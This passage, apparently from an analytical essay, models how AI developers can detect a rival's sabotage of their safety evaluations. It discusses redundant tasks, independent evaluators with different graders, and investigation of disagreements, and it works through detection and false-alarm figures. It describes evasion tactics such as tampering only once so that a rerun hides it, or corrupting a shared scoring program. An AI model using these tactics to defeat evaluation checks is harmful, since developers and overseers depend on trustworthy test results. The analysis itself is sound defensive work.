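| 400 | 17% | 5% | 17% |
| 4,000 | 92% | 5% | 92% |

Using more tasks makes sabotage much easier to detect, but only if the saboteur has reached just one of the two teams. If both teams use the same corrupted scoring program, they will agree on the wrong answer, as fast16's victims would have. Repeating a test can also lower f, because a temporary fault usually disappears on the second run. A saboteur could exploit this by tampering only once, so the developer should keep the first run's records instead of simply replacing its result.

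Independent evaluators raise q because a saboteur has to corrupt a second organisation. They offer much less protection if they all use the same downloaded test questions or the same company's model as a grader. Using different software and grading models solves that problem but makes honest disagreements more common. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic's testing software caused OpenAI's models to make errors that had nothing to do with safety. It would help to run every evaluator's tools on the same older model first, so that the evaluators could measure how much they usually disagree before anyone had a new model to sabotage.

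A developer can also reduce false alarms by investigating a disagreement before retaliating. Suppose comparisons catch 92% of sabotage (q = 0.92) but also raise an alarm in 30% of honest rounds (f = 0.3). In the earlier sharing game, cooperation at that f requires a q of at least 0.85, so it is only just sustainable. If investigators then confirm 60% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms, q falls to 0.55 and f to 0.015. The developer misses more sabotage, but cooperation is much easier to sustain because it now requires a q of only 0.18.

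That calculation assumes that investigators can trace the sabotage, but none of these three defences makes that possible by itself. The victim would need records of who changed its test files and when. It might also need records from inside the rival company, which embedded evaluators could perhaps obtain if their contracts allowed it.
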